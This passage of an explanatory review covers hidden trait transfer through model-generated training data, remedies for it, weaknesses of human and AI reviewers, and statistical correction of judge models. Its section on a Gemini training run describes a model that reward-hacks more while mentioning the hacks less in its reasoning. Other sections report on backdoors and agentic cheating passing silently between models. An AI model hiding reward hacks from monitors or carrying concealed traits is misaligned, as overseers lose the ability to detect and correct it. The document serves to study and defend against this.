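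If the student starts from different weights, it has a different $J$ and the inequality no longer follows. This fits the experiments, in which numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher changed a GPT-4.1 nano student but not a student based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Traits did pass between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same earlier version. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (*Nature*, 2026) therefore limits its claim to teachers and students whose base models are the same or "behaviourally matched".

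Pipelines often meet this condition by design. Preference data works best when it comes from a model closely related to the one being trained, so models A and C in the running example may well share a base model.

### Does the effect survive ordinary training?

Number sequences are unusual training data, so researchers have looked for the effect in ordinary prose. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, March 2026), a teacher model told to love an animal paraphrased 1,000 sentences about other subjects, with instructions to preserve the meaning exactly. One model scored each paraphrase for accuracy and a second rechecked a sample, rejecting about 2%. The researchers also removed any paraphrase containing words linked to the animal.

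Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the paraphrases raised its preference for dolphins by 19.1 percentage points and for eagles by 11.1 points, compared with a student trained on paraphrases from a neutral teacher. The preference for elephants and for wolves rose by between 2 and 3 points, and the result for owls could have been chance.

The researchers then had the dolphin teacher paraphrase insults, such as "Dolphins are vicious bullies who terrorize other sea-creatures." The student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points. Paraphrases of the same insults by a neutral teacher made no significant difference, so exposure to text about dolphins doesn't explain the rise. No person checked the paraphrases systematically, and the researchers can't rule out small differences in meaning that the judges missed.

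In June, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) argued that the effect is fragile. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, is a form of fine-tuning that freezes a model's weights and trains a small set of extra ones, called an adapter. The adapter's rank is a number that limits how complex it can be. With Qwen2.5-7B, the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks. The model answered "wolf" 8.9% of the time before training, 50.4% after training at rank 32, and 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning, which trains all the model's weights.

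The prompt mattered as much as the rank. The table shows the percentage of times the model answered "wolf" after training at rank 32. The Qwen and ChatGPT prompts differ only in the assistant and company they name.

| System prompt during training | Tested with Qwen prompt | Tested with no prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4 | 12.9 | 19.9 |
| ChatGPT | 0.7 | 13.0 | 95.7 |
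| None | 2.3 | 16.0 | 18.8 |

Nief and colleagues traced much of this to the name "Qwen" in the prompt. Most of the effect on cat and eagle preferences returned when they switched the adapter on only while the model processed that name, but little of it remained when they switched the adapter on everywhere except there.

The March and June results conflict less than they appear to. Gisler and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how the service works. If it trains adapters, the paraphrase result may not extend to full fine-tuning. The dependence on context is also compatible with the March result. The test questions lacked the paraphrasing instruction used in training, but the usual chat formatting was presumably present in both training and testing, and Nief and colleagues found that such formatting can be enough to trigger the effect.

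In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) got a preference to transfer through full fine-tuning in October, using Pythia-160M, a very small open model. They used plain gradient descent, which required a much higher learning rate than the more common Adam method. Transfer therefore does not require adapters in every model, and the negative result in June may partly reflect the training settings.

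To settle this, someone would need to train one open model on the same paraphrases with adapters and with full fine-tuning, using a range of learning rates and amounts of data for each. They would then need to test every student under matching and different prompts. If full fine-tuning never transferred the trait at settings that taught the task well, Nief and colleagues would be right for most practical purposes. Tang and colleagues found that longer training can strengthen the transfer but also makes the model worse at ordinary text, so a developer might reject some of the affected students anyway.

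Their other experiments weaken the rule that teacher and student must share a base model. They trained thousands of students on number sequences and counted how many developed a stronger preference than every comparable control. By chance alone, the share of such students in any row of the table would rarely exceed about 4%.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Typical rise among those students, percentage points |
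|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer between unrelated models occurred in these experiments, but it was usually small. The middle column shows only whether a student beat the controls, and the researchers tried many training settings, so the percentages don't predict how often an ordinary pipeline would be affected. Using a teacher from a different family would probably reduce the risk without removing it, and might produce less useful training data.

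Part of the signal can be as simple as using some numbers slightly more often than others. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the frequencies the teacher had used, so that no number depended on the prompt or on the number before it. These sequences still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in Pythia and 5% to 36% in OLMo. A program could measure the difference in frequencies, given a neutral teacher for comparison, but a reviewer couldn't tell from the frequencies alone that they had anything to do with elephants.

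### When the teacher only gives scores

In on-policy distillation, the teacher only rates the student's tokens, so a reviewer who reads the text sees nothing the teacher wrote. Tang and colleagues tested whether the student can still pick up a preference from the teacher. They trained a teacher on invented documents in which people love bears the most, and had it rate a student's continuations of ordinary text. They screened out any text that mentioned bears.

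The preference transferred more consistently than it did through numbers. A few hundred different texts, each used many times, produced about 90% of the effect of 20,000 texts. Much of the effect came from the probabilities the teacher gave to animal names that the student hadn't written, but a smaller effect remained when the researchers removed 43 such names from the calculation.

Judge B in the running example passes on much less information, since it only picks one of two answers, but that may still be enough to transfer a hidden trait. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues, 2026) cites work on transferring hidden traits through the selection of preference data, even when the biased model writes none of it.

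Most of these experiments concern favourite animals, which are easy to measure and harmless. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that more complex behaviour can also transfer, including better letter counting, a tendency to cheat on tasks a model carries out as an agent, and a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off). The effect depended heavily on the exact set-up, so these results show that such transfer is possible but not how often it happens by accident.

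### Ways to suppress or find a hidden trait

In September 2026, Yanagisawa and colleagues tested a remedy they call liminal training. It adds a penalty for drifting away from the model the student started as:

$$\text{imitation loss} + \lambda(t)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{start}} \,\|\, \pi)$$

In the main experiments, the weight $\lambda$ stays at 1 for the first of three passes through the data and then falls steadily to zero. This schedule constrains the student early, when it tends to acquire the trait, and lets it learn the task later. Applying the penalty late worked less well and reduced task performance more.

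They tried this on five open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows changes from the starting model, in percentage points. The trait was measured as the average probability that an answer began with the teacher's animal.

| Measure | Ordinary fine-tuning | Liminal training |
|---|---|---|
| Trait, from number sequences | +3.0 | +0.2 |
| Trait, from mathematics solutions | +3.32 | +0.85 |
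| Trait, from mathematics solutions, Gemma-3-4B only | +13.32 | +4.14 |
| Mathematics accuracy | +23.0 | +22.2 |
| Mathematics accuracy, Llama-3-8B only | +34.8 | +27.5 |

On average, the student lost less than one point of mathematics accuracy. Llama-3-8B lost 7.3 points, which is a lot given that it had barely picked up the trait. Gemma-3-4B kept almost a third of the trait. Two alternatives, rewording the prompts and freezing some of the model's layers, were less consistent. Liminal training also protects only against traits the teacher adds. If the student already has the trait at the start, a penalty for drifting will tend to preserve it.

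A developer can use liminal training without knowing what the trait is, but then cannot tell whether it worked. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, tried to identify the trait. They used one teacher to generate datasets for ten tasks, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the same model on each dataset. A trait present in all the teacher's data should change every copy in much the same way, while the changes from learning useful skills should vary with the task.

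They measure this by taking a direction in the model's weights and recording how far each copy moved along it. The inconsistency of the direction is

$$\rho = \frac{\text{variance of the movements}}{(\text{average movement})^2}$$

If three copies moved 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 units along one direction, that direction's inconsistency would be about 0.007. If they moved 2, 5 and 8 units along another, its inconsistency would be 0.24. The second direction has the larger effect, but the method searches for directions like the first, which is more likely to be the trait because it is far more consistent.

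Subtracting the direction from a new student removed its animal preference with almost no loss on the task. Pushing the student far along the direction made it mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France. This second result is more useful to reviewers, because they could discover the trait without knowing what to ask about.

So far the researchers have tested only one 7-billion-parameter model, with adapters, and only on animal preferences. The method always returns some direction, even when there is no trait, so people have to interpret the result. It may also miss traits that appear only under certain conditions, such as backdoors. Another approach is to look at how each training example would change the model. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) found that these changes correlate with the teacher's steering vector.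 That could eventually help people audit a dataset before training on it.

### How training can remove the evidence

Reviewers can miss hidden traits because these never appear in the text. Training can also remove evidence that reviewers used to have. For example, models sometimes state in their written reasoning that they are about to exploit a flaw in a test. Guan, Wang and colleagues note in *Monitoring Monitorability* that monitoring this reasoning has been effective for detecting misbehaviour, but warn that it may stop working under different training procedures.

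Google found an example in one of its own small training runs, which was not part of any production model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) explains that a penalty for reward hacks, which are shortcuts that score well without properly doing the task, had accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the figures in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

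Over the training run, features of the solutions that go with hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Words about hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, so a reviewer who searched the reasoning for such words would have seen a great improvement.

If hacks as a whole also rose by 26%, every 100 hacks at the start would have become 126. The model would have mentioned about 80 of them, down from about 89, and kept silent about 46, up from 11. This is only a rough guide because it combines two different measures. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. The pressure on the reasoning therefore probably caused the silence, although two runs are not much evidence of how large the effect would be elsewhere.

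Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning, and cites this run as an example of why. The same mistake would be easy to make in the running example. Developers might show B the reasoning along with each answer, hoping for better verdicts, and B might mark down any answer whose reasoning mentions taking a shortcut. C could then learn to keep taking the shortcut without mentioning it. Showing the reasoning only to human reviewers avoids that direct pressure. Reviewers would still need to check the answers as well, because a shortcut the reasoning doesn't mention can only show up there.

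### Testing the teacher and the student

*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., October 2026) showed that training data can pass good screening and still make a model misaligned.

Reading the data is still worthwhile, but people also need to test the model that wrote it and the model trained on it. Testing A before it writes the 10,000 pairs can reveal a trait that may be much harder to see in what A writes about other subjects. Gisler and colleagues recommend evaluating the model that generates the data and tracking where data came from. A provenance record would also show whether A and C share a base model.

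Reviewers can't predict how much of a trait C will acquire by testing A. Tang and colleagues trained teachers on documents that stated a preference either at the beginning or at the end. The two sets of teachers were about equally biased, but those trained on documents that stated the preference at the beginning passed on substantially less of it. Reviewers therefore need to test C after training too, preferably alongside a control student trained on the same prompts with data from a different teacher. If a trait is as strong as in the owl experiment, a few dozen answers from each student are enough to show the difference. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 12% to 14%, reviewers would need about 4,400 answers from each. A program can count the mentions of owls in that many answers, but someone first has to think of testing for that preference.

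The tests should also include the prompts and formatting that the developers used in training. The wolf preference that reached 95.7% under the ChatGPT prompt did not appear under the Qwen prompt. Similarly, Egan and colleagues found that students that had acquired preferences from written reasoning showed little sign of them on the standard questions, but showed more when also asked to reason step by step.

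Ordinary behavioural tests would still miss a model that behaves well only during testing. Cloud and colleagues are especially concerned that a teacher could pass on this kind of misalignment, since both the teacher and its data could look harmless. They call for safety evaluations that go deeper than behaviour, which would mean examining the weights and activations of A and C. Tools for this are promising for detecting animal preferences, but they have not yet been shown to detect a dangerous trait in a large model.

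## How well do people review what models produce?

Unlike the hidden traits in the owl experiments, many faults in model-written data are visible to a careful reviewer, but people still miss a lot of them. Some reviewers defer to the model without really checking its answer. Others want to check but lack the knowledge or time. Others pass the work to another model and submit the result as their own judgement. The pipeline's records would show the pair as checked by a person in every case, but each problem needs a different remedy.

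### Deferring to the model

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, including wrong ones. Anchoring contributes to this bias because people's judgements shift towards the first answer they see.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured how a model's suggestions affect people's annotations, using 410 annotators and more than 7,000 annotations. In the main experiment, people read 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York about health and COVID-19 vaccines, and chose which of 20 themes applied to each. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it. One group worked unaided, while three others saw GPT-4's suggestions as plain text, as text marked as coming from AI, or as options already highlighted.

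| Measure | No suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five people also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five people also chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| Average time per excerpt | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |
| GPT-4's score with the human labels as answer key | 0.47 | 0.79 |

The last row shows F1, a score that drops when a model adds labels that aren't in the answer key or misses labels that are. A perfect score is 1. GPT-4's score rose by two thirds, although its labels were the same, because the people writing the answer key had seen them. The number of excerpts labeled with the theme "basing decisions on data" rose from 4 to 19. The suggestions made people more confident but saved no time, though the groups that saw them had one extra question to answer. Telling people that the suggestions came from an AI made little difference.

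Some of GPT-4's suggestions may have been better than what people would have chosen alone. The themes are a matter of interpretation, and Schroeder and colleagues think crowd workers may be especially easy to influence. But a developer who wants to know whether people agree with judge B can't find out by asking people who have already seen B's answer.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) had 2,784 people check ten greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves and planted errors in some of them. People caught 82% of the errors in which digits were wrong and about 77% of those in which the figure came from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that required them to apply the definitions printed on the screen. One correct figure looked wrong to anyone who didn't know two different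 accounting methods, and only 21% of people accepted it.

People were therefore good at comparing a number with a table and poor at applying written rules, and reviewing B's verdicts against a specification is mostly the second kind of work. Poor reviewers can even make the data worse. Suppose B is wrong on a share $e$ of pairs, and reviewers catch a share $c$ of those errors but also overturn a share $f$ of B's correct verdicts. The share of wrong labels after review is

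$$e(1-c) + (1-e)f$$

This is lower than $e$ only if

$$f < \frac{e\,c}{1-e}$$

If B is wrong on 16% of pairs and reviewers catch 82% of its errors, review improves accuracy as long as they overturn fewer than about 16% of its correct verdicts. If they catch only 31%, that limit falls to about 6%. These limits are only illustrative because the catch rates come from a different task, but a team can estimate its own reviewers' catch rate ($c$) and the share of correct verdicts they overturn ($f$).

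Everyone in the experiment saw a suggestion, so we can't tell from it whether people made mistakes because they deferred to the suggestion or because the task was hard. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, summarises a study of 223 health professionals that also measured their accuracy without AI advice. Correct advice helped them a great deal, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were with none.

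Beck and colleagues also found that, among the participants who had answered a survey about AI a week earlier, the sceptics were more accurate, mainly because they let fewer errors through. Whether the first three suggestions were correct or wrong made no difference. When people had to type in the right value after rejecting a suggestion, they rejected fewer suggestions, whether right or wrong. Overall accuracy hardly changed (68% against 66%), but the drop in rejections suggests a risk for the design of review forms. If accepting B's verdict takes one click and overturning it requires writing a paragraph, reviewers will probably overturn it less often than they should.

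Not every experiment finds that reviewers defer to the model. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), students corrected many of the model's mistakes. One group accepted 73% of the suggestions in the first round and 72% in the second, and another accepted 68% and then 69%. The stable rates suggest that the students did not become more trusting, but don't measure how many wrong suggestions the students accepted.

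### Harder cases and less practice

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called the ironies of automation. A machine takes over the routine work and leaves people the cases it can't handle, which are usually the hardest. Without the routine work, people also lose the practice that would have prepared them for those cases.

The same could easily happen in the running example. If B settles the clear pairs and sends reviewers only the ones that are difficult for it, a new reviewer would have to learn the specification from borderline cases alone.

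Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend Bainbridge's point to AI agents, claiming that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that an agent produces more plans, actions and text than anyone can follow, and keeps asking its user for approval. The user gets tired and starts approving by habit, or because the explanation reads well. Since the agent does the work, the user also gets less practice at it and becomes worse at spotting mistakes. They warn that developers may then treat the approvals as evidence of success and train on them. This training rewards whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries that are easy to skim, and makes the next model harder to oversee.

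The last step matters most for a training pipeline, because it turns a reviewer's fatigue into a systematic error in the data. It is also the least established step, since Mitchell and colleagues did not test it experimentally. They present it as a potential loop, supported by separate findings about fatigue, flattery and overreliance.

Some evidence suggests that people's unaided skill declines when they rely on AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviewed studies of doctors who use AI for diagnosis. In one, after doctors began using AI routinely in colonoscopies, the share of unassisted examinations in which they found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. This was a single before-and-after study, so other changes may have contributed to the drop. In a Swedish trial of breast screening with about 106,000 women, AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0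 to 6.4 per 1,000. AI support can therefore improve doctors' results even if their unaided skill declines. A hospital may find that acceptable, but it should worry a developer more if they need people to test a model independently, because that test relies on unaided skill.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for people to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that people have to authorise as it goes. This reply is weaker for training data, because people can review it when they have time. Reviewers can still get tired and lose practice, and the paper proposes regular work without AI to keep their skills up. In the running example, reviewers could judge some ordinary pairs themselves every week, even though B would probably have got them right.

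### Answering before seeing the model's answer

The obvious remedy for deference is blind labelling, in which people record their own judgement before seeing the model's. Schroeder and colleagues' unaided group in effect tested this, and its results differed greatly from those of the other groups. Other projects already use blind labelling. The annotators in *WhoSaidIt* (2026) saw a model's output only after making their first judgement. This kept their labels independent and still let them use the output to find things they had overlooked, such as an Italian comment meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!" that belonged under "vegetarian". For *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), three physicians labelled 50 items without knowing which model had written them or what the AI judges had decided.

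*Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) argues that blind labels are hard to produce and interpret when the criterion is complex. It also argues against having people check a model's proposals, because they would probably end up rubber-stamping them. Instead, experts decide what information a good answer must contain, and the model only looks for that information. This uses expert time well, but someone still has to check that the model finds the information correctly, and that check is best done blind.

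A developer can get most of both benefits by storing two labels for each pair: the reviewer's first choice, and the reviewer's choice after seeing B's verdict and reasons. The developer can use the first label to test B, while the second may well be better for training C, since people overlook things.

Blind labelling doesn't reveal whether a reviewer is paying attention. To check that, Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors, and giving reviewers who miss them a break, a different task or more training. Beck and colleagues' experiment shows that planted errors can measure reviewers' performance, but that the result depends largely on which errors are planted. The same reviewers would catch about four in five planted errors if all were wrong digits, but fewer than one in three if all broke a rule. Neither paper tested whether planted errors also make reviewers more careful.

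### Lacking the knowledge or the time

A reviewer who works alone and tries hard may still be unable to tell which answer is better. One sign of this is that capable people disagree. In the TASTE study of research proposals, experienced safety researchers agreed on only an estimated 77% of pairs, even after discussion and with the close calls removed.

How much people agree also depends on the question they get. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three annotators assessed legal reasoning that models had produced about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The study measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement observed, $D_o$, with the disagreement expected by chance, $D_e$:

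$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Three annotators scored how comprehensive the reasoning was on a scale from 1 to 5. Alpha was 0.09, meaning they disagreed only 9% less than chance would predict, yet all three ranked the three set-ups in the same order. People can apparently agree on which of several things is better without agreeing on what each score means, which is a good reason to ask reviewers for comparisons.

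Three model judges agreed with each other much more than the human raters did, with an alpha of 0.41, but their scores correlated only weakly with the average human score (0.16 to 0.33). The study concludes that the judges' scores follow a pattern that models share rather than human judgement. That may be right, but an average of three human scores this noisy is unreliable, so even an excellent judge would not match it closely.

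Expertise only partly protects reviewers from accepting wrong AI output. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, non-specialists and junior trainees accept wrong output more often, and people defer more when an output is harder to verify. In an experiment Sánchez describes, 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions, and even the very experienced ones were right 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was correct but only 45.5% when it was wrong. In another trial, wrong advice from a model misled physicians who had been trained in AI literacy. It makes sense to have a paediatrician review pairs about medicines for children, but the paediatrician should also label them without seeing the model's labels.

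Giving reviewers more time is also an incomplete remedy. Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, task rotation, and shifts, based on fatigue research, but they did not test these measures. Beck and colleagues found almost no simple correlation between time and accuracy, although people who took longer were somewhat more accurate after adjusting for attitudes and demographics. Their experiment did not randomly assign lighter workloads, so the effect of giving people more time is unknown.

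### Reviewers with a model's critique

Another way to help reviewers is to have a model point out possible faults. OpenAI tried this with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to find errors in code that ChatGPT had written. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe how they trained it:

1. Contractors edited ChatGPT's code to insert subtle bugs, and wrote down what each bug was.
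2. They checked that an existing critic model missed each bug in at least one of three attempts.
3. They ranked several critiques of the altered code, knowing where the bug was.
4. The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings, and used it to train CriticGPT by reinforcement learning.

The contractors agreed with each other more when they had a description of the planted bug to judge against.

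CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors reviewing unaided. The contractors came from the pool that worked on ChatGPT, had a median of five years' experience with Python, and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. McAleese and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to people making fewer comments, then to gaps in their knowledge (of a particular Python library, for instance), and then to the difficulty of the bugs. At that rate, one person would need more than four years to review the 10,000 pairs in the running example, and would still miss a lot.

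CriticGPT invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. Longer critiques caught more real problems but also contained more false ones. On naturally occurring bugs, contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique were more thorough than contractors working alone, and about as thorough as the model alone. Their critiques contained fewer invented bugs than the model's but more than those of contractors working alone, so their main contribution was to remove false alarms. They often deleted CriticGPT's comments but less often added their own, which suggests that a critique also steers where reviewers look.

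OpenAI then ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a first reviewer had rated flawless, most of which did not involve code. When the critic reported a problem, a second reviewer checked the answer using the critique, and in 24% of cases found a fault that substantially lowered the rating. In a separate test without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly low ratings 6% of the time. Part of this gap exists because the critic selects which answers get a second review, which is useful in itself, and part may exist because reviewers defer to the critique. The researchers did not test whether the improved labels led to a better model, and they warned that critics could introduce consistent new biases into the labels.

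Newer AI critics find more than CriticGPT did. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. They found that 81.8% of the points raised only by AI reviewers were correct. Two human reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper only 3.4% of the time, compared with 5.1% for a human and an AI reviewer and 20.9% for two AI reviewers. A panel of three AI reviewers commented on 83% of the parts that a human panel did, but made only 46.3% of the human panel's specific criticisms. Adding one AI reviewer to a human panel therefore helps a lot, but replacing the whole panel with AI reviewers would lose about half of what people notice.

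*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a trial of AI reviews at AAAI-26, a major AI conference. In a survey with 5,834 responses, authors and reviewers preferred the AI reviews to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. The survey was optional and measured opinion, so it is weaker evidence than the scientists' point-by-point assessment.

People don't always benefit from access to a good model. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, physicians with GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult diagnostic cases and physicians without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians with GPT-4 seem to have relied on it too little, so a general warning to distrust AI would not have helped them. Reviewers need a way to tell when the model is right, such as a quotation from the specification or a program they can run.

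Sharing one AI critique among several reviewers can also make their judgments less independent. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a test in which four people rated work based on the same AI critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original conference reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The sample is too small to prove much, but anchoring would produce this narrower spread. If four reviewers take their errors from the same critique, their reviews may be little more informative than one. Reviewers would stay more independent if they wrote down their own concerns before opening the critique.

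### Passing the work to another model

Human labels are useful because they come from outside the loop of models. In *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) reported for the technology site 404 Media that some contractors had used AI to produce these labels. OpenAI relies on contractors to rate and criticise ChatGPT's answers, and some projects have more than ten thousand of them, according to an internal document. Two contractors said that people had been fired for using AI, and one said they saw others using it "all the time". Another, who had been dismissed, admitted using AI for "a little boost" in work they did not enjoy. Mercor, a company that supplied some of the contractors, said its contracts forbid the practice and it immediately removes anyone it catches.

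Cox gives no estimate of how common this is, and the sources are anonymous, so the report can't show how much of OpenAI's human feedback is affected. It does show that the problem exists among the people whose judgement is supposed to correct the models. Another contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, described choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst. Choosing at random between two answers gives the wrong one about half the time, and deliberately picking the worst does so nearly always, so a few such workers can do disproportionate damage.

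In June 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid 44 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to summarise medical abstracts (*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). They trained a classifier on summaries that people had written before ChatGPT existed and on summaries by ChatGPT, then ran it on the workers' summaries. It labelled 21 of the 46 as AI-written, or 15 with a much stricter threshold. As a check, they also logged keystrokes, and the classifier labelled all five summaries that workers had typed without pasting anything as human-written.

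*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), a larger follow-up, used Prolific, a platform aimed at researchers. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) ran a survey about drones on both platforms and looked for people who copied questions and pasted in long answers, or who admitted using AI.

| Study | Platform | Responses | Estimated AI use |
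|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues, June 2023 | Mechanical Turk | 46 summaries | 33–46% |
| Veselovsky and colleagues, July 2023 | Prolific | 168 summaries | 33–35% |
| Xu and Malkin, summer 2025 | Prolific | 50 surveys | 8% |
| Xu and Malkin, summer 2025 | Mechanical Turk | 49 surveys | 84% |

The table can't establish a trend over time because the tasks and methods differ, but it does show that where workers are recruited can matter a great deal. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants in 2025 had closely related internet addresses, which may mean that some were working together.

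### Why copied labels no longer test the model

Suppose B agrees with careful people on a share $p$ of pairs, and reviewers copy a share $q$ of their labels from B. A copied label agrees with B whether B is right or wrong, so the measured agreement is

$$m = (1-q)\,p + q$$

If B's true agreement is 80% and reviewers copy 40% of the labels, measured agreement is 88%. Calculating true agreement from measured agreement requires knowing $q$, the share of labels reviewers copy. A measured 88% would mean a true agreement of 82% if reviewers copied 33% of labels, 78% if they copied 46%, and 88% if they copied none.

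Contractors are more likely to use a popular chatbot than B itself. The inflation is then smaller, but it remains whenever the chatbot agrees with B more often than careful people do. Errors that the two models share are the hardest to find, because the "human" label will repeat them. Copying also weakens the protection that fresh human data gives against model collapse. If people had copied 40% of the human portion of a dataset labeled 10% human, only 6% of the dataset would be human.

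AI-written answers can also stay in a dataset after someone notices them. Of 100 researchers surveyed for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 had noticed AI-written responses in their data, and about six of those kept them without any special treatment.

### What discourages copying

In the follow-up study, Veselovsky and colleagues tested ways to keep 720 workers from using AI. They asked some workers directly not to use it, blocked copying and pasting for some, and showed some the text as an image. Estimated AI use was 27.6% without any of these measures and about 16% when a direct request was combined with either obstacle. Quality fell somewhat, because workers who received the request left more of the important keywords out of their summaries. A buyer who looked only at the quality of individual summaries would have preferred the AI-written ones, because they kept more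 keywords than human ones, but they also resembled each other more.

Xu and Malkin also got mixed results. On Prolific, a simple request reduced the number of suspected AI users from four in 50 to none, though this could be due to chance. On Mechanical Turk, where they blocked pasting, nearly 30% of the responses were very poor, and about 14% arrived without keystroke data, perhaps because people had disabled the script. Blocking pasting also removes one of the best clues to AI use.

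The instructions that Cox obtained tell reviewers to look for repetitive words, punctuation typical of AI and very fast work rather than rely on AI detectors. Speed may be a poor clue, since the people Xu and Malkin suspected of using AI took, if anything, longer than the others. The other clues require written text. A contractor who asks a chatbot which of two answers is better and then clicks on that answer produces none, although a log might show that they copied the two answers.

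Pay is an obvious cause of careless review. People who earn a fixed amount per item earn more per hour by working faster, and a model can make that easy. Beck and colleagues offered the most accurate 10% of workers a £0.75 bonus on top of £1.95, but it made no meaningful difference. The bonus was small and most people had little chance of winning it, so this doesn't rule out better schemes. Mitchell and colleagues sensibly propose removing output targets and rewarding careful review, but they did not test this.

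Planted items can also help detect reviewers who copy their answers from chatbots. The errors used to check attention are ones a careful person would catch, but detecting copying requires pairs that careful people judge one way and most chatbots the other. Xu and Malkin added such a question to their survey after AI users in a pilot answered a similar one differently from other people. It asked for the shape of a red ball. Most people answered "round" or "a circle", while 80% of suspected AI users wrote "sphere" or "spherical".

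## How many human labels are enough, and which items should people check?

Suppose developers have to decide whether C may replace A. B compares 10,000 pairs of answers, one from each model, and picks C's answer in 58% of them. People label 500 further pairs without seeing B's verdicts, and prefer C's answer in 53%. B's figure is precise but may be biased. The human figure is unbiased, but with only 500 labels it could easily be off by 4 percentage points. Developers can combine the two by using the small human sample to correct for bias in B's much larger set of verdicts.

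### Correcting a judge with 500 labels

The best-known way to do this is prediction-powered inference. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, built it on an older technique from survey statistics. B also judges the 500 pairs that people labelled. The estimate is then B's average over the 10,000 pairs, plus the average difference between people and B on the 500:

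$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j - f_j)$$

Here $f$ is 1 if B prefers C's answer and 0 otherwise, $y$ is the same for a person, $N$ is 10,000 and $n$ is 500. If B prefers C's answer in 59% of the 500 pairs and people prefer it in 53%, the correction is −6 points and the estimate is 58 − 6 = 52%.

This estimate stays unbiased however wrong B is. If B overrates C by 6 points on average, for whatever reason, the first term is 6 points too high and the second averages −6 points. If B picked C's answer every time, the first term would be 100%, the second would be −47 points, and the estimate would be 53%, the same as the human figure. The method corrects only the average. It doesn't fix B's wrong verdicts on individual pairs or show which ones they are.

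Correcting a judge's scores with human labels can change the conclusion even when the judge agrees well with people. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives a simulated example. A student adds rules for plain writing to a system prompt, and a judge model gives 60 outputs from each version a score out of 25. The judge's scores show no real difference (−0.08 points), but the judge is biased towards long answers and the new rules make answers shorter. The student then labels 15 random outputs per version. The judge's agreement with these labels looks excellent (0.83, where 1 is perfect), yet the corrected estimate is that plain writing gained 1.43 points (95% interval 0.53 to 2.32), close to the true gain of 1.5 built into the data.

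Arawjo also simulated comparisons in which there was no real difference. For scores on a five-point scale, uncorrected judges produced the most false findings when their agreement with people was between 0.80 and 0.90. This is probably because a very consistent judge has so little random error that its bias appears as a statistically significant difference.

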